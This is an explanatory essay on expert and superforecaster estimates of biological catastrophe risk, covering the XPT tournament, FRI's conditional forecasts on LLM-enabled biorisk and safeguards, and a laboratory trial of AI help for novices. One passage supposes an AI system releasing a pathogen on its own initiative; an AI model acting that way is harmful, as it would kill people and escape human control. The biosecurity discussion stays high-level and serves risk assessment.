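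The expert figures in the final survey also come from only seven people. All 89 superforecasters and all 14 biorisk experts completed the first survey, but only 73 superforecasters and half of the biorisk experts completed the last one. The median of seven answers is the fourth highest, so the experts' 1% for extinction is one person's answer. If someone above the median had dropped out and someone with a low estimate had stayed, the median would have been the next answer down, which could easily be ten times lower. The superforecasters' median depends much less on who finished.

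Williams also reports that all the groups thought biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters, for example, estimated a 0.07% chance of extinction from nuclear war and a 0.38% chance from AI, both well above their figure for pathogens. But nuclear experts put extinction from nuclear war at about 0.5%, half of what biorisk experts gave for engineered pathogens, so engineered pathogens rank above nuclear war when each estimate comes from specialists in that risk. Ord thinks an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics is about thirty times as likely as one from nuclear war.

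Rodriguez mentioned a paper by Matt Clancy on whether the benefits of scientific research outweigh the dangers. Its results differ greatly depending on whether he uses the superforecasters' figures or the experts'. Karger advises running the calculation with both and being less confident in the conclusion if it changes. He also warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups.

### Attacks and laboratory escapes by 2050

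The tournament also asked about specific ways a human-caused disaster might happen. The figures below are median expected numbers of events by 2050, not probabilities.

| Type of event | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory escape that kills at least 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Non-state bioweapon attack that kills at least 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| State bioweapon attack that kills at least 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 |
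| Non-state bioweapon attack that kills at least 100,000 | 0.038 | 0 |
| State bioweapon attack that kills at least 100,000 | 0.15 | 0 |

The experts aren't always the more pessimistic group here. They expected fewer laboratory escapes and fewer of the largest attacks.

Both groups gave high forecasts for attacks that kill at least 1,000 people. According to Williams, no non-state group is suspected of ever having killed that many people with a bioweapon, and only one state did so in the twentieth century, when Japan attacked China. At a rate of one state attack per century, about 0.3 would be expected by 2050, but the superforecasters forecast 1. They also forecast 1 attack by non-state groups, or about 3.6% a year. That is higher than the 2.2% a year implied by the median in Lugar's survey, which looked pessimistic after two decades without such an attack.

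FRI also asked about national weapons programmes. The median expert predicted that 10.5 countries would be thought to have an active programme by 2050, and the median superforecaster predicted seven. For named countries, participants predicted what share of an expert panel would agree that the country had a programme at some point between 2022 and 2050. Both groups gave high figures for Russia (experts 95%, superforecasters 80%) and North Korea (92.5% and 80%). For the United States, experts predicted 8.5% and superforecasters 30%.

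### The forecasters' arguments

Forecasters who put the risk from natural pathogens below what history suggests mainly cited medical advances. Some forecasters thought that climate change, new patterns of land use, denser populations and faster travel would raise the risk, and several teams added that ageing populations would be more vulnerable. One team argued that many of the worst epidemics in history happened when an existing disease reached people with no immunity to it, as smallpox did in the Americas. Few such populations are left in a connected world, so a comparable disaster would need a new human pathogen. If that's right, the base rate should exclude some of the largest historical epidemics.

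The teams often listed these considerations without saying how much weight each deserved. But both groups' median forecasts for a natural pathogen killing over 1% of humanity were less than half the 20–24% implied by the historical record, so they thought modern conditions had removed most of the risk.

The dispute over which human-caused disasters to count extended to much older events. Some forecasters included the siege of Caffa in 1346, which, according to a popular story, brought the Black Death to Europe. If the story were true, the siege would be a biological attack with many millions of victims, but Williams cites historical work suggesting that it made little difference to the epidemic. Forecasters also mentioned the colonial use of smallpox against Indigenous peoples in America and Australia. The base rate for very large attacks is zero or slightly above zero, depending on whether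 forecasters include such cases.

Most teams therefore relied on arguments about technology and motive. They generally agreed that making or altering pathogens would become easier, so more people would be able to do dangerous work. Several thought creating a dangerous pathogen would be easier than defending against one. The teams disagreed about how hard it is to produce a pathogen deadly and contagious enough to meet the question's threshold, and about whether anyone who had one would manage to use it.

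Many forecasters thought that bioweapons had little strategic value because they are expensive and difficult to develop, have no record of effective use, and can't be aimed. One participant, after listing bullets, poisons and nuclear weapons as alternatives, was "struggling to see the incentive for a state to resort to biological weapons". This is a good argument about governments that want to win a war and have territory to protect, but it is weaker for a group that wants to kill as many people as possible and may see the lack of aim as an advantage. Some forecasters made this point, and added that countries without nuclear weapons might want a biological deterrent, or that future technology might make the weapons cheaper and more selective. Arguments about motive don't apply to laboratory accidents.

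The superforecasters' numbers don't closely match the argument about states. They expected about four times as many state attacks as non-state attacks with at least 100,000 deaths. Perhaps they thought that only governments could organise an attack on that scale, and gave this more weight than the doubts about motive.

### Do the experts' answers fit together?

The experts put the chance that an engineered pathogen would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 1%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.01%. Yet the experts' median forecast for the number of bioweapon attacks killing at least 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, for both states and non-state groups. The superforecasters expected about 0.19 such attacks. It seems odd that the group far more worried about extinction expected no large attacks.

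Williams offers two explanations. One or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular pathways. Or the experts may have been thinking of pathways the questions didn't cover, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own initiative. The tournament defined a non-state actor as an individual, group or organisation without official ties to a government, and it isn't clear that an AI would count. The second explanation would require the experts to have attributed much of the risk to AI. They may have, since participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biology, but no one recorded such an argument for the extinction forecast.

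Some of the inconsistency may come from the dates and the form of the answers. Spread evenly over the century, the experts' 10.25% gives only about a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity by 2050, or 0.04 expected events. The chance would be lower still if the experts also believed that the danger would grow as the technology spread. Someone who puts the chance at 4% or less could easily write 0 when asked how many attacks there will be, because none is by far the most likely number. The superforecasters' 0.038 for non-state attacks is the sort of answer given by people used to thinking in expected values.

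This doesn't fully reconcile the experts' forecasts. An attack that kills 100,000 people ought to be much more likely than one that kills 80 million, so even a low forecast for the larger disaster should imply a noticeable one for the smaller. The same experts expected 3.4 attacks with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050. To expect that many but none that kill 100,000, they would have to think that attacks almost never grow beyond thousands of deaths, and that the engineered pandemics they fear will come later or from accidents. Someone could hold this view, because many agents don't spread from person to person, which would limit attacks with them, while a contagious engineered virus might kill either very few people or a great many. But the view fits poorly with the experts' forecast for laboratory escapes, which was lower than the superforecasters'.

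Different experts may have answered the two questions. The bioweapon questions were optional, and Williams notes that only a few experts responded to some questions. If the same seven people had answered both, at least four must have put extinction at 1% or more and at least four must have forecast zero large attacks by non-state groups, so at least one person held both views. If the respondents differed, possibly nobody did. The medians of a small and changing group are therefore weak evidence that any individual expert was inconsistent.

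### Recruitment from the effective altruism community

According to a passage from the full report, quoted in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. The 42% covers experts on all subjects, not just the 14 biorisk experts. Attendance is also a crude measure of involvement in the movement, since people can go once out of curiosity, or share its concerns and never attend. Still, the difference is large, and people often join the movement because they worry about human extinction.

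When a reader asked Williams about the biorisk experts' backgrounds, FRI declined to name their institutions, citing confidentiality. It said the experts were probably more worried about catastrophe than, for instance, people at the Global Health Security Conference, and that it wasn't sure what a representative sample of biorisk experts would look like. FRI then edited the post to make the warning clearer.

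Another commenter argued that the experts would have been a self-selected group even without the effective altruism link. Superforecasters already think of themselves as people who enter forecasting tournaments in their spare time, but for a busy scientist, taking part is a strange thing to agree to. Scientists who do agree may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including arguments that humanity might not survive the century. The commenter suggested running the same tournament with academics in unrelated fields to show how much of the experts' pessimism reflects who agrees to take part.

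Karger thinks some selection may also have narrowed the measured gap between experts and superforecasters. He told Rodriguez and Harris that the most worried experts might have been too busy reducing the risks to spend four months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger. If others declined for the same reason without saying so, the superforecasters who joined were more worried than superforecasters in general, and the true gap is larger than the measured one.

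Karger is not very concerned about the expert sample, because the experts' estimates resemble those in earlier work. But much of that work came from the same few Oxford researchers, who have close ties to effective altruism, so the estimates would also be similar if FRI had recruited from the same circle. Karger accepts that the experts were a convenience sample and younger on average than people might assume. He would prefer to invite a sample from a defined list of specialists, as a well-known survey of AI researchers does.

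### How little the two groups moved

Debate during the tournament mostly did not bring participants' views closer together, as its organisers had hoped it would. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few minds changed, even among the most active participants. Karger gives AI as an example of convergence. The experts' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The experts' final median was still about eight times the superforecasters', and Karger suspects that news during the tournament may have caused some of the change.

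Between the first survey and the last, the groups' forecasts of extinction from engineered pathogens moved further apart. The superforecasters' median fell by about a factor of ten, while the experts' rose slightly. Williams checked whether dropouts caused this and found the same pattern among people who completed both surveys. The superforecasters may have become more comfortable with very small probabilities after months of practice, or the arguments about bioweapons' limited value may have persuaded them that the extreme cases were even less likely. There is no way to tell which, because nobody could discuss the question.

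Drop-out makes the small changes in forecasts harder to interpret. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger considers this a serious problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, but not for the final forecasts, because those who stayed changed theirs so little. He thinks those who left would probably not have changed their views much either. That is plausible, but for biology the seven remaining experts are too few to check it.

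Karger and colleagues find the stalemate hard to explain if participants were weighing evidence carefully, since four months of arguments should then have changed some minds. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where they would not risk embarrassment for decades. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. This evidence concerns AI and may not apply to the biorisk experts, though their forecasts were also much less extreme for 2050 than for 2100.

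Participants gave more mundane reasons in comments on the announcement. One needed about 90 minutes for a single initial forecast on a pandemic question and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. They described their teammates as "just a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects and had wanted to arrange calls. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, found some of them excellent and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In some exchanges, an expert based a forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion stalled.

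More time might not have brought the XPT's participants closer to agreement. In a later FRI project on AI, 22 people, some very worried and some sceptical, each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Their views still hardly converged, although Karger thinks they came to understand each other's arguments well. That makes poor discussion a less likely explanation for the XPT's results, at least on AI.

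Participants were also paid for predicting other people's views, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that those who were best at this gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This might mean that better judges see less risk, or only that people whose views are close to the middle find it easier to guess where the middle is. Scores on the short-run questions don't help to choose between these explanations, because the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

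Karger would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. In a follow-up on nuclear risk, his team surveyed about 100 experts instead of bringing them together for months, partly to avoid so many dropping out. Williams sees a different problem in the XPT's use of all-things-considered forecasts. An expert who gave a 3% chance of an engineered catastrophe had to guess, among much else, whether governments would require DNA-synthesis companies to screen their customers. Two people who agreed about the biology could give different answers because one trusted governments more. Williams suggests asking forecasters for the risk under each of several stated policies.

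## Forecasts that assume particular AI capabilities and safeguards

Williams later tried out that suggestion by leading an FRI study of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Participants gave three forecasts of the risk of a human-caused epidemic: one with no assumptions, one assuming that AI had reached a stated level of skill, and one assuming that governments and companies had also taken stated precautions. Williams, Righetti and colleagues reported the results in July 2025 in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

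FRI surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a news story on Wish Pittsburgh's website. The participants therefore answered with the chatbots of late 2024 in mind.

The expert panel was much stronger in biology than the XPT's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that 27 of the 46 experts claimed expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology, which involves hands-on experiments rather than computer work. Eleven claimed only biosecurity and eight only wet-lab biology, so about three-quarters claimed wet-lab expertise. Most of the panel (78%) had doctorates.

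FRI found these people among the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology labs, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, biosecurity think tanks, and attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity. Like the people at the Oxford conference, the workshop attendees were probably more worried than most biologists, but this is less likely to be true of the laboratory faculty. FRI calls this the largest study yet of expert views on how language models might help people make biological weapons, but 46 people is a small panel for estimating probabilities well below 1%.

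### The event and the baseline

Every question was about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. "Human-caused" covers accidents as well as attacks. The threshold is low compared with the XPT's worst cases, and the World Health Organization estimates that seasonal flu kills more people than that in an ordinary year.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or about one such epidemic every 330 years if the risk stayed the same. Whether that is high or low depends on which past epidemics count as human-caused. In 1977 an H1N1 flu virus nearly identical to strains from the 1950s spread around the world, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. It killed about 700,000 people by the usual estimate. If it counts, there has been at least one human-caused epidemic of this size in the eight decades since the Second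 World War, a rate of a little over 1% a year. If COVID-19 also came from a laboratory, the rate doubles. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3% must either doubt both cases or think that laboratories have become much safer.

The XPT's superforecasters had been somewhat more pessimistic. Their forecasts of attacks on this scale work out to nearly 0.7% a year, excluding accidents.

### Supposing that AI can do something

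After making their baseline forecasts, participants forecast the risk of a 2028 epidemic again under thirteen AI capability scenarios. In each scenario, they assumed that an AI system had achieved a particular result in the first quarter of 2026.

In one scenario, participants supposed that AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments developed by the non-profit SecureBio. In another, they supposed that AI had performed strongly on long-form written questions about biological threats. FRI also had participants suppose that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus.

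A test score is very different evidence from a change in what non-experts can do, because an AI system could do well on a written test and still be of little use to someone in a lab. The influenza scenarios assume that AI provides practical help, but they still leave out much of what separates making a virus from causing an epidemic.

The two years or so between the supposed result and the epidemic give people time to misuse the capability. They also give companies and governments time to react, so every answer includes a guess about their response.

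It is easy to misread the baseline as the risk without AI. It is the forecaster's overall estimate, which already allows for the chance that AI gets this good. If *p* is the probability that AI reaches the result by early 2026, a consistent forecaster's numbers should satisfy

baseline = *p* × (risk if AI reaches the result) + (1 − *p*) × (risk if it doesn't).

The median expert's baseline was 0.3% and the median forecast with the VCT result was 1.5%. If one person held both views, *p* could be at most 20%, because at 20% the first term alone accounts for the whole 0.3%. At a *p* of 10%, the risk if AI falls short is

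(0.3% − 0.1 × 1.5%) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.17%.

A small *p* is what one would expect here, since most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030.

The equation also implies that a forecaster who learns that AI has reached the result should replace the baseline with the conditional forecast. The main attraction of the design is that participants commit to how much a piece of evidence would change their forecasts before anyone knows whether it will arrive or has a reason to explain it away. In this case the evidence arrived within months, when SecureBio and FRI found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team on the VCT.

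### The median forecasts

| What experts supposed | Median risk of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with closed model weights, protection against jailbreaks, and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Some of the other capability scenarios also raised the median to about 1.5%. Over a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% if the annual risk stayed at 0.3%, and 14% if it stayed at 1.5%.

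Superforecasters gave answers similar to the experts', according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts and superforecasters in the XPT also differed less on smaller disasters, so agreement at a threshold of 100,000 deaths isn't surprising.

In the second and third rows of the table, the median risk is slightly higher if AI has only done well on a virology test than if it has enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus. One would expect the opposite.

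Part of the explanation may be how the median is calculated. With 46 answers, the median is the midpoint of the 23rd and 24th, and people tend to give round numbers. If one of the middle two experts wrote 1% and the other wrote 1.5%, the median is 1.25%, and one person changing their answer could eliminate the difference. But this explains only why the test came out higher, not why the two are so close when the influenza scenario is a far more direct statement about what dangerous people could do.

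Participants may have thought that any AI system able to match top virologists would also be very useful to non-experts, which would make the two scenarios much the same. Or they may have thought that making influenza would matter less than it sounds, because few people want to cause an epidemic. A third possibility is that they raised their baseline by about the same amount for any alarming development, much as people in other surveys adjust too little when only the size of a disaster changes. If so, the forecasts contain less information about particular capabilities than the use of thirteen scenarios suggests.

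Because the event includes accidents, the fivefold rise probably understates how much the experts thought AI would raise the risk of an attack. If half of the 0.3% baseline comes from ordinary laboratory accidents, which a chatbot for novices would hardly affect, then the risk of an attack rises ninefold, from 0.15% to 1.35%. Righetti separately modeled attacks by lone individuals and got a rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, on somewhat different assumptions about AI. The two results are not independent, since Righetti is also the second author of the FRI study.

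### How much disagreement a median can hide

FRI's chart of the capability scenarios has a 95% confidence interval around each median. As in the 2026 Delphi study, these intervals don't show the range of the experts' opinions, and a reader who mistakes them for that range will think the experts broadly agree.

In a later FRI survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a nearly identical question that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, even though AI had by then passed the VCT threshold. The interquartile range was 0.005% (1 in 20,000) to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

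Because the starting forecasts differ so much, a fivefold rise in risk leads to very different results. It takes a forecast of 0.005% a year to 0.025%, which is still far below the median forecast made without assuming any particular AI capability. Someone who starts at 1% a year would end up at 5%, a risk that many governments would treat as an emergency.

The ratio between two medians may not describe anybody, either. Take three forecasters:

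| | Baseline | If AI matches the virologists | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 times |
| B | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2 times |
| C | 1% | 2% | 2 times |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 2 times |

The medians are the same as the FRI experts', and comparing them gives a fivefold increase in risk. But two of these three people think the risk doubles, and none thinks it rises fivefold. Finding the typical increase requires calculating each person's ratio and then taking the median of those ratios.

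One likely source of disagreement is whether biological attacks are rare because few people have the skill to carry them out or because few people want to. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) presents both views. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that powerful AI lends intelligence to malicious people of average ability, and that there may be many of them. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on long-term risks, notes that terrorism is rare and that "most people don't want to do terrorism". If Amodei is right, giving skill to novices could multiply the risk many times over. The same AI system would change the risk very little if nearly everyone who wants to start an epidemic would still be put off by the expense or the danger, or would rather use a bomb.

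Others doubt that AI provides the necessary skill. *Bird flu poses bigger pandemic threat than AI-generated virus* (Pickover, 2026) quotes Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, as saying that engineering a pathogen with advanced AI still takes quite sophisticated people, though he expects the barriers to fall. A forecaster who shares his view could find the VCT result impressive and barely change their estimate for 2028. The same forecaster might raise it sharply if asked to assume that half of non-experts could make influenza, because that scenario assumes that AI does provide the skill.

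### Harm or signal

The 1.5% conditional forecast is the probability of the epidemic in worlds where AI has become as good as the virologists. Those worlds may differ from the rest in many other ways, so the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is not necessarily the increase in risk that AI would cause by reaching that level.

If AI matches top virologists on a test by early 2026, years earlier than most participants expected, then AI in general is probably advancing faster than they thought. Much better AI tools of other kinds might exist by 2028, and governments would have had less time to prepare for them. A forecaster could therefore raise their risk estimate a great deal in response to the test result, even if they believed the skill it measures was harmless.

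An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose there are only two ways AI might develop:

- Fast progress has a probability of 10%, and the risk of an epidemic in 2028 is then 2%.
- Slow progress has a probability of 90%, and the risk is then 0.1%.

The baseline is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.29%. Now suppose that AI matches the virologists in 90% of the fast worlds and 4% of the slow ones, and that the test result itself has no effect on the risk in either. Once we learn that AI has matched them, the probability of fast progress is

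(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 0.71,

and the risk is 0.71 × 2% + 0.29 × 0.1% ≈ 1.45%. This forecaster reproduces both of the FRI medians almost exactly, and thinks that skill at virology questions causes no harm at all.

Probably nobody holds such a pure version of the view, but there is some evidence that forecasters associate general AI progress with danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts thought a deadly global catastrophe involving AI was five times as likely if AI progress was rapid as if it was slow. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves society and its policies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before one killed 10% of humanity. A disaster of that size is much larger than the epidemic in the 2025 study, so the matching factor of five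 is probably a coincidence.

Very capable AI can also be a sign of lower risk, because a world that has it might also have better vaccines and faster outbreak detection by 2028, or governments that acted because the test results alarmed them. The conditional forecast combines all of these effects with any direct harm from AI.

The ambiguity matters more to some users of the forecast than to others. A health ministry deciding how many masks to stockpile can use the 1.5% whatever the cause, because it only needs to know how high the risk is. A regulator deciding whether AI companies should stop their models from answering virology questions needs to know how much of that risk the answers cause. If the forecasters reasoned like the hypothetical forecaster above, blocking the answers would lower the models' test scores without reducing the risk.

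FRI's influenza scenarios partly separate the effect of a capability from what it implies about AI progress in general, because they state the harmful ability directly. It would be cleaner to ask about the same capability twice, once without mentioning AI in general and once assuming that AI is otherwise progressing as expected. If the second forecast were much closer to the baseline, most of the rise in the first would have come from what the capability implied about general progress. FRI has since started asking about general progress separately. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models, includes estimates of how risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

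The same ambiguity gives participants a fair excuse for not moving their forecasts to 1.5% when the VCT result came in. They had been asked to imagine a remarkable AI system in 2026, but the system that passed was o3, a 2025 chatbot that people could try themselves. Someone who had pictured a machine that could run a laboratory might reasonably conclude that the test was easier to pass than they had thought, and that passing it meant less. But a forecaster who used this excuse every time AI reached a capability earlier than expected would never update. Forecasters would do better to state in advance what else they expect to be true of an AI system that passes the test, and then check whether it is.

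The outcome in 2028 also won't show who was right. The VCT condition has been met, so people can in principle score the 1.5% forecast, unlike a conditional forecast whose condition never comes true. But one year without the forecast event will barely help distinguish between forecasts of 1.5% and 0.3%.

### What the safeguards were worth

FRI then asked participants to keep the assumption that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and to suppose that two sets of precautions were in place.

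The first safeguard would require AI companies to keep frontier models, the most capable of their time, proprietary and their weights closed. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Companies would also have to protect their models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer requests it is supposed to refuse.

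Under the second, major economies would require companies that make custom synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders and customers for anything suspicious.

With both sets of measures, the median expert's forecast in the 50% scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. The safeguards removed about nine-tenths of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the baseline. In the 10% scenario, the measures also brought the forecast close to the baseline.

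People often quote this result without mentioning that it assumes closed weights. Even the key findings in FRI's own summary mention only protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening, and the requirement that models be proprietary appears further down. This is a large omission because protection against jailbreaks does little if anyone can download the model and alter it. A presentation published by the California State Assembly also distinguishes between open and closed models. Companies have repeatedly patched closed models to stop them disclosing dangerous material, but nobody can patch an open model in the same way after its release.

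The 0.4% figure is for all of the measures together, so it doesn't show how much any one of them would help. We can make a rough guess if we assume that the AI measures and the screening work independently and that each blocks the same share of the added risk. Each would then have to block about two-thirds of the added risk for the two together to block nine-tenths. With only one of them in place, the risk would be around 0.6%, twice the baseline.

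However, it is doubtful that the barriers are independent. RAND (2026) argues in its plan for defence against AI-enabled biological attacks that different attackers call for different defences. Losing access to materials and information may stop a lone individual with little money or training. A well-funded group or a state programme can get around such barriers, and RAND thinks that raising its costs or its chance of being caught is more likely to work. If so, two barriers tend to stop the same weak attackers and miss the same strong ones, so the second adds less protection than the calculation assumes.

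The safeguard forecasts also mix direct effects with signals, since safeguards can both reduce risk and be a sign that it is already lower. If all the major economies require DNA companies to screen their orders, their governments have taken biological risk seriously and managed to agree on something. They have probably also spent more on detecting outbreaks and watching for terrorists, and some of the fall to 0.4% may come from these other efforts. But governments might have passed such laws only because something had already gone badly wrong.

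The 0.85-point reduction also understates how much the safeguards would lower the risk compared with a world that took no precautions. The 1.25% forecast reflects whatever precautions participants expected by 2028, so an expert who was already confident that screening would be mandatory had no reason to lower their forecast when FRI told them to assume it.

Even so, these answers are a clear improvement on the 2026 Delphi study, which left each participant to interpret "pragmatic mitigations". These forecasters were at least considering the same laws, even when their forecasts differed.

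### Which of the safeguards exist

None of the measures was fully in place by the autumn of 2026, though companies had gone furthest with protection against jailbreaks. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. These precautions are voluntary, and it is uncertain how well they hold. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) notes that SecureBio was unsure how well the biological safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would withstand attempts to get around them.

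The assumption about closed weights is the furthest from true. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private, but other developers, many of them Chinese, publish theirs, and no major economy is known to forbid it. Teran reports that the gap between the leading countries' AI programmes has narrowed. She also sees signs that Alibaba, a large Chinese publisher of open models, may be moving towards closed releases for commercial reasons. Safeguards for open models are still among the proposals in RAND's plan. An open model could defeat this safeguard without being the best in the world, as long as it gave non-experts the help that the scenario describes. Models that trail the leaders will eventually reach any fixed level of skill.

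Closed models can leak as well. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to vetted partners, mainly because of its hacking ability. Within days there were reports of unauthorised access.

The United States has a voluntary framework for screening DNA orders. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would require DNA-synthesis companies to screen orders and verify customers' identities. In the spring, Teran thought it was unclear whether the bill would advance, and in August RAND still listed wider screening of products and customers among the measures it wanted. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends a universal requirement that includes private-sector orders. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, backed a public letter asking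 Congress for mandatory screening, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

The European Commission proposed screening duties in December 2025 as part of a draft Biotech Act. Such proposals need approval from both the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

A law could also meet the survey's condition without doing what the forecasters had in mind. Teran reports that analysts doubt whether the screening method in the American bill will keep up with AI design tools, and that some propose judging an order by what the sequence does instead of how closely it resembles known threats. IFP's target is for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, so a determined buyer could look for a provider that doesn't. Experts who pictured near-perfect screening should have given quite different answers to FRI's question from those who pictured 80% coverage.

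The condition also referred to "major economies", and RAND thinks several of its nine proposed measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone. Some of the nine would take years to build and test, which leaves little time before 2028.

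## Forecasts of a laboratory trial of AI help for novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a laboratory trial to test whether AI models help people with almost no laboratory training. The models included OpenAI's o3, which matched the best virologists on the VCT. FRI asked forecasters to predict the result. The answer came within months, which is rare for questions about biological risk.

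### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Everyone first had four hours of general training in using language models.

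Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff taught them laboratory safety but no techniques, so they had to work out for themselves which methods and materials to use. Three core tasks stood in for the main stages of building a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants also had a warm-up task in handling small volumes of liquid and a task in measuring RNA. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

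The researchers preregistered their main measure, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three. The table combines these results with the task-by-task figures in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
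| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

### What so few successes can show

The main result depends on very few people. Judging by the percentages, 14 people in the AI group and nine in the internet group produced the virus, but fewer of the 14 than of the nine had also assembled the DNA. If two more of the 14 had done so, the AI group would have done better than the internet group.

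Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. They had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and chose the number of participants to detect that difference. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

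The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group did better by 14 percentage points (p = 0.059). If AI made no difference, a gap at least this favourable to AI would appear about 6% of the time. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was 17 points (p = 0.025). These p-values aren't adjusted for testing several tasks, so one result this strong could be luck. But the AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

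The researchers fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. It assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related, so a task with many successes helps to estimate the effect on a task with few. It also allows for differences in skill between participants. The model estimates that AI multiplies success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps.

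The researchers chose this analysis after the trial. One weakness is that most of the successes came from handling liquids and growing cells, so its estimate of the effect on the hard tasks depends partly on the effect on the easy ones. Sceptics dispute that inference because they would expect a chatbot to explain routine procedures well but to be much less useful when an experiment fails for no obvious reason.

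The results favour AI more consistently when the tasks are broken into steps. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people in the AI group than in the internet group completed the step. The exception was the last step in assembling DNA. The results for these steps aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step must have completed the earlier ones.

The trial was also easier in some ways than what a real attacker would face, and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain any materials, and the virus was easier to make than influenza. But they worked alone, weren't allowed to study the subject at home, and had eight weeks, while a determined person could take a year.

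The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, and Sentinel Bio. Each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. Random assignment, blind judging and an analysis plan registered before anyone knew the group assignments leave little room for a sponsor to influence the main result.

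### What forecasters expected

FRI surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before they could know the result. Parry and colleagues report these median forecasts for the share of each group that would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
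| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

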